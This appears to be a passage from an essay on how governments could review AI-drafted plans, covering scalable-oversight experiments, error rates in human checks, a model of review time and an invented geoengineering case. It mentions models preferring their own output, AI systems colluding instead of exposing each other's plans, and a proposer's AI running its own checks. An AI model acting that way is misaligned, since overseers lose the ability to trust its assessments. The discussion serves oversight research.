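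In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to treat its objection as testimony instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result resembles what happened at NuScale, where the advisory committee's warning about boron was useful because engineers went back to the calculations.

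In these experiments, a single independent critique gave most of the benefit and further rounds of argument added almost nothing, which helps reviewers who have little time. The best format may also depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. The weakest judges did 6.3% better than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3 to 4% worse.

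People also make mistakes when they carry out a check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for this with two error rates, one for checks that pass a false claim and one for checks that the person performs wrongly. Suppose these are at most 10% and 5%. A false claim then survives one check with a probability of at most 15%, and three independent checks with a probability of at most

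$$0.15^3 \approx 0.003$$

or 0.3%. The guarantee is only as good as those two rates, which somebody has to estimate for each use. If the same misunderstanding affects all three checks, the figure stays near 15%.

An AI system may be a poor judge of plans written by AI. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. An AI system asked by a government to compare its own plan with one by human experts might therefore wrongly prefer its own. A model from another company may be less biased, but it could make the same mistakes if both were trained on similar material. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable systems to cooperate with each other instead of exposing each other's plans.

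In most of these experiments the researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell when a method worked. A government reviewing a real plan would not know the right answer, so it could only assume that methods tested on puzzles also work on plans.

### Which parts of a review AI can shorten

AI can shorten any work that consists of reading, calculating or looking for objections. It can compare every revision of an application, rerun an analysis under hundreds of assumptions and write a critique overnight. The panel that assessed the new attack on lattice cryptography in two weeks used AI models in this way. Cunningham suspects that AI systems may be better referees than authors.

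But some questions can't be answered from the documents. NuScale had to build and test a valve, and the physicists who worried about burning nitrogen had to wait for a new cyclotron. Nobody can learn whether a treatment helps cancer patients live longer without waiting. An experiment can sometimes shorten the wait, as when the weapons laboratories made plutonium age faster, and an AI system might think of more such experiments. People would still have to build the equipment and run the experiments.

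Negotiation and consent also take time, because people need to consult others and change their minds. AI could have summarised the Cambridge board's 75 hours of testimony in minutes, but residents might not have accepted a decision from a board that had not heard it.

Suppose a review needs $R$ months of reading and calculation and $W$ months of tests and talks, one after the other. If AI makes the reading and calculation $s$ times as fast, the total is

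$$T = \frac{R}{s} + W$$

An ordinary review with 18 months of desk work and 12 months of tests takes 30 months. If AI makes the desk work ten times as fast, the review takes 13.8 months, and at a hundred times as fast it takes 12.2. Starting the tests on the first day would save a little more, but the review would still take at least a year.

This matters for a developer that is only slightly ahead of its rivals. Openly available models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, according to an October 2026 finding listed on *Jaeho Lee*, Epoch AI's page of that researcher's work. The leading companies are probably closer to each other than that. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's best model 166 points on Epoch's general index and Anthropic's best 164.

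A developer with a two-year lead, the gap that Yudkowsky assumed, could finish the 13.8-month review and still be ahead. With a six-month lead, it would fall behind before the tests were over. This would put it under pressure to approve the plan early, and it might argue, perhaps correctly, that a less careful rival would otherwise act first. The developer would have to weigh the harm from delay, as a drug regulator does, but it would be reviewing a plan that it wanted to carry out itself.

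The developer could prepare in advance, as mathematicians did when they built Mathlib. Wei notes that an answer key or a good set of tests makes later checking much faster. Laboratories could measure the properties that many possible plans would depend on, and governments could agree beforehand on who must approve what. A developer could also choose a less ambitious plan that people can test in a few weeks, or try to agree with its rivals to wait. Such an agreement would gain the most time, but it would have to be reached early, since negotiating it could use up a short lead.

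### An invented example: cooling the planet

In this invented example, an AI system drafts a 9,000-page plan to cool the Earth. Aircraft would spread a newly designed mineral powder in the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, where it would reflect a little sunlight. According to the plan, this would cool the Earth by 1°C within ten years and do little harm to rainfall or the ozone layer. A commission of governments has to decide whether to allow it.

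Each of the older methods can reach part of the plan:

| Part of the plan | Method | What AI could speed up | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of cooling the Earth too much | Worst-case calculation | Nearly all of it | Effects on particular regions |
| Whether particles cool the Earth | Evidence from volcanoes | Searching old records | Decades of steady release |
| Changes in rainfall | Independent climate models | Writing and running the models | Mistakes the models share |
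| Damage to the ozone layer | Laboratory tests | Choosing and analysing the tests | Reactions that occur only in the real stratosphere |
| Software that sets the dose | Formal proof | Nearly all of it | Whether the permitted dose is safe |
| Governments that object | War games | Playing many times | Moves that no player thinks of |
| Permission from the people affected | Hearings and negotiation | Drafting and translation | Whether they agree |

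The worst-case calculation is the easiest to follow. Suppose the powder could block at most 1.5 watts of sunlight per square metre, even if every grain stayed up and reflected perfectly, and that the Earth would cool by at most 1.2°C for each watt. The cooling could then never exceed

$$1.5 \times 1.2 = 1.8\,^{\circ}\text{C}$$

A physicist could check this in an afternoon if someone had measured how well the powder reflects light. The check would rule out a new ice age, but not a drought in India.

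The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo also provides some evidence. It cooled the Earth by roughly half a degree for a year or two, without lasting disaster. But the aircraft would spread a new mineral for decades, whereas a volcano releases sulphur in a single burst. As with the fast debris from cosmic rays, this difference between the natural case and the planned one might matter.

A rival company's AI could look for objections, and the commission's scientists could check the most serious ones. The commission could also plant a few errors in a copy of the plan to see how many its reviewers found. If the proposer's AI ran some of the commission's checks, the commission would need to repeat a sample of them with people and tools the proposer did not supply.

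A war game might expose a danger that the climate models leave out. Suppose the monsoon fails in the third year. The government of a country with a large air force might blame the powder and threaten to shoot down the aircraft. If the flights stopped, the powder would soon fall out of the air, and the warming it had offset would return within a few years. The commission would need an answer to that threat even if the plan had not caused the drought.

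The commission might prefer to start with a small trial, but a trial small enough to be harmless may also be too small to measure. Suppose the Earth's average temperature varies at random by about 0.1°C from year to year. The average over $n$ years is then uncertain by $0.1/\sqrt{n}$. To make that uncertainty half the size of a cooling effect $d$, the trial would have to last

$$n = \left(\frac{0.2}{d}\right)^2 \text{ years}$$

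If a dose cooled the Earth by 0.1°C, the cooling would take four years to detect, and if it cooled the Earth by 0.01°C, 400 years. Satellites could measure the reflected sunlight much sooner, but rainfall varies more from year to year than temperature does, so changes in it might take longer to detect.

The commission could approve only the 0.1°C stage, publish the conditions for stopping, and ask the affected countries again before raising the dose. AI might reduce the work before the first flight from years to months, but the trial would still take at least four years.
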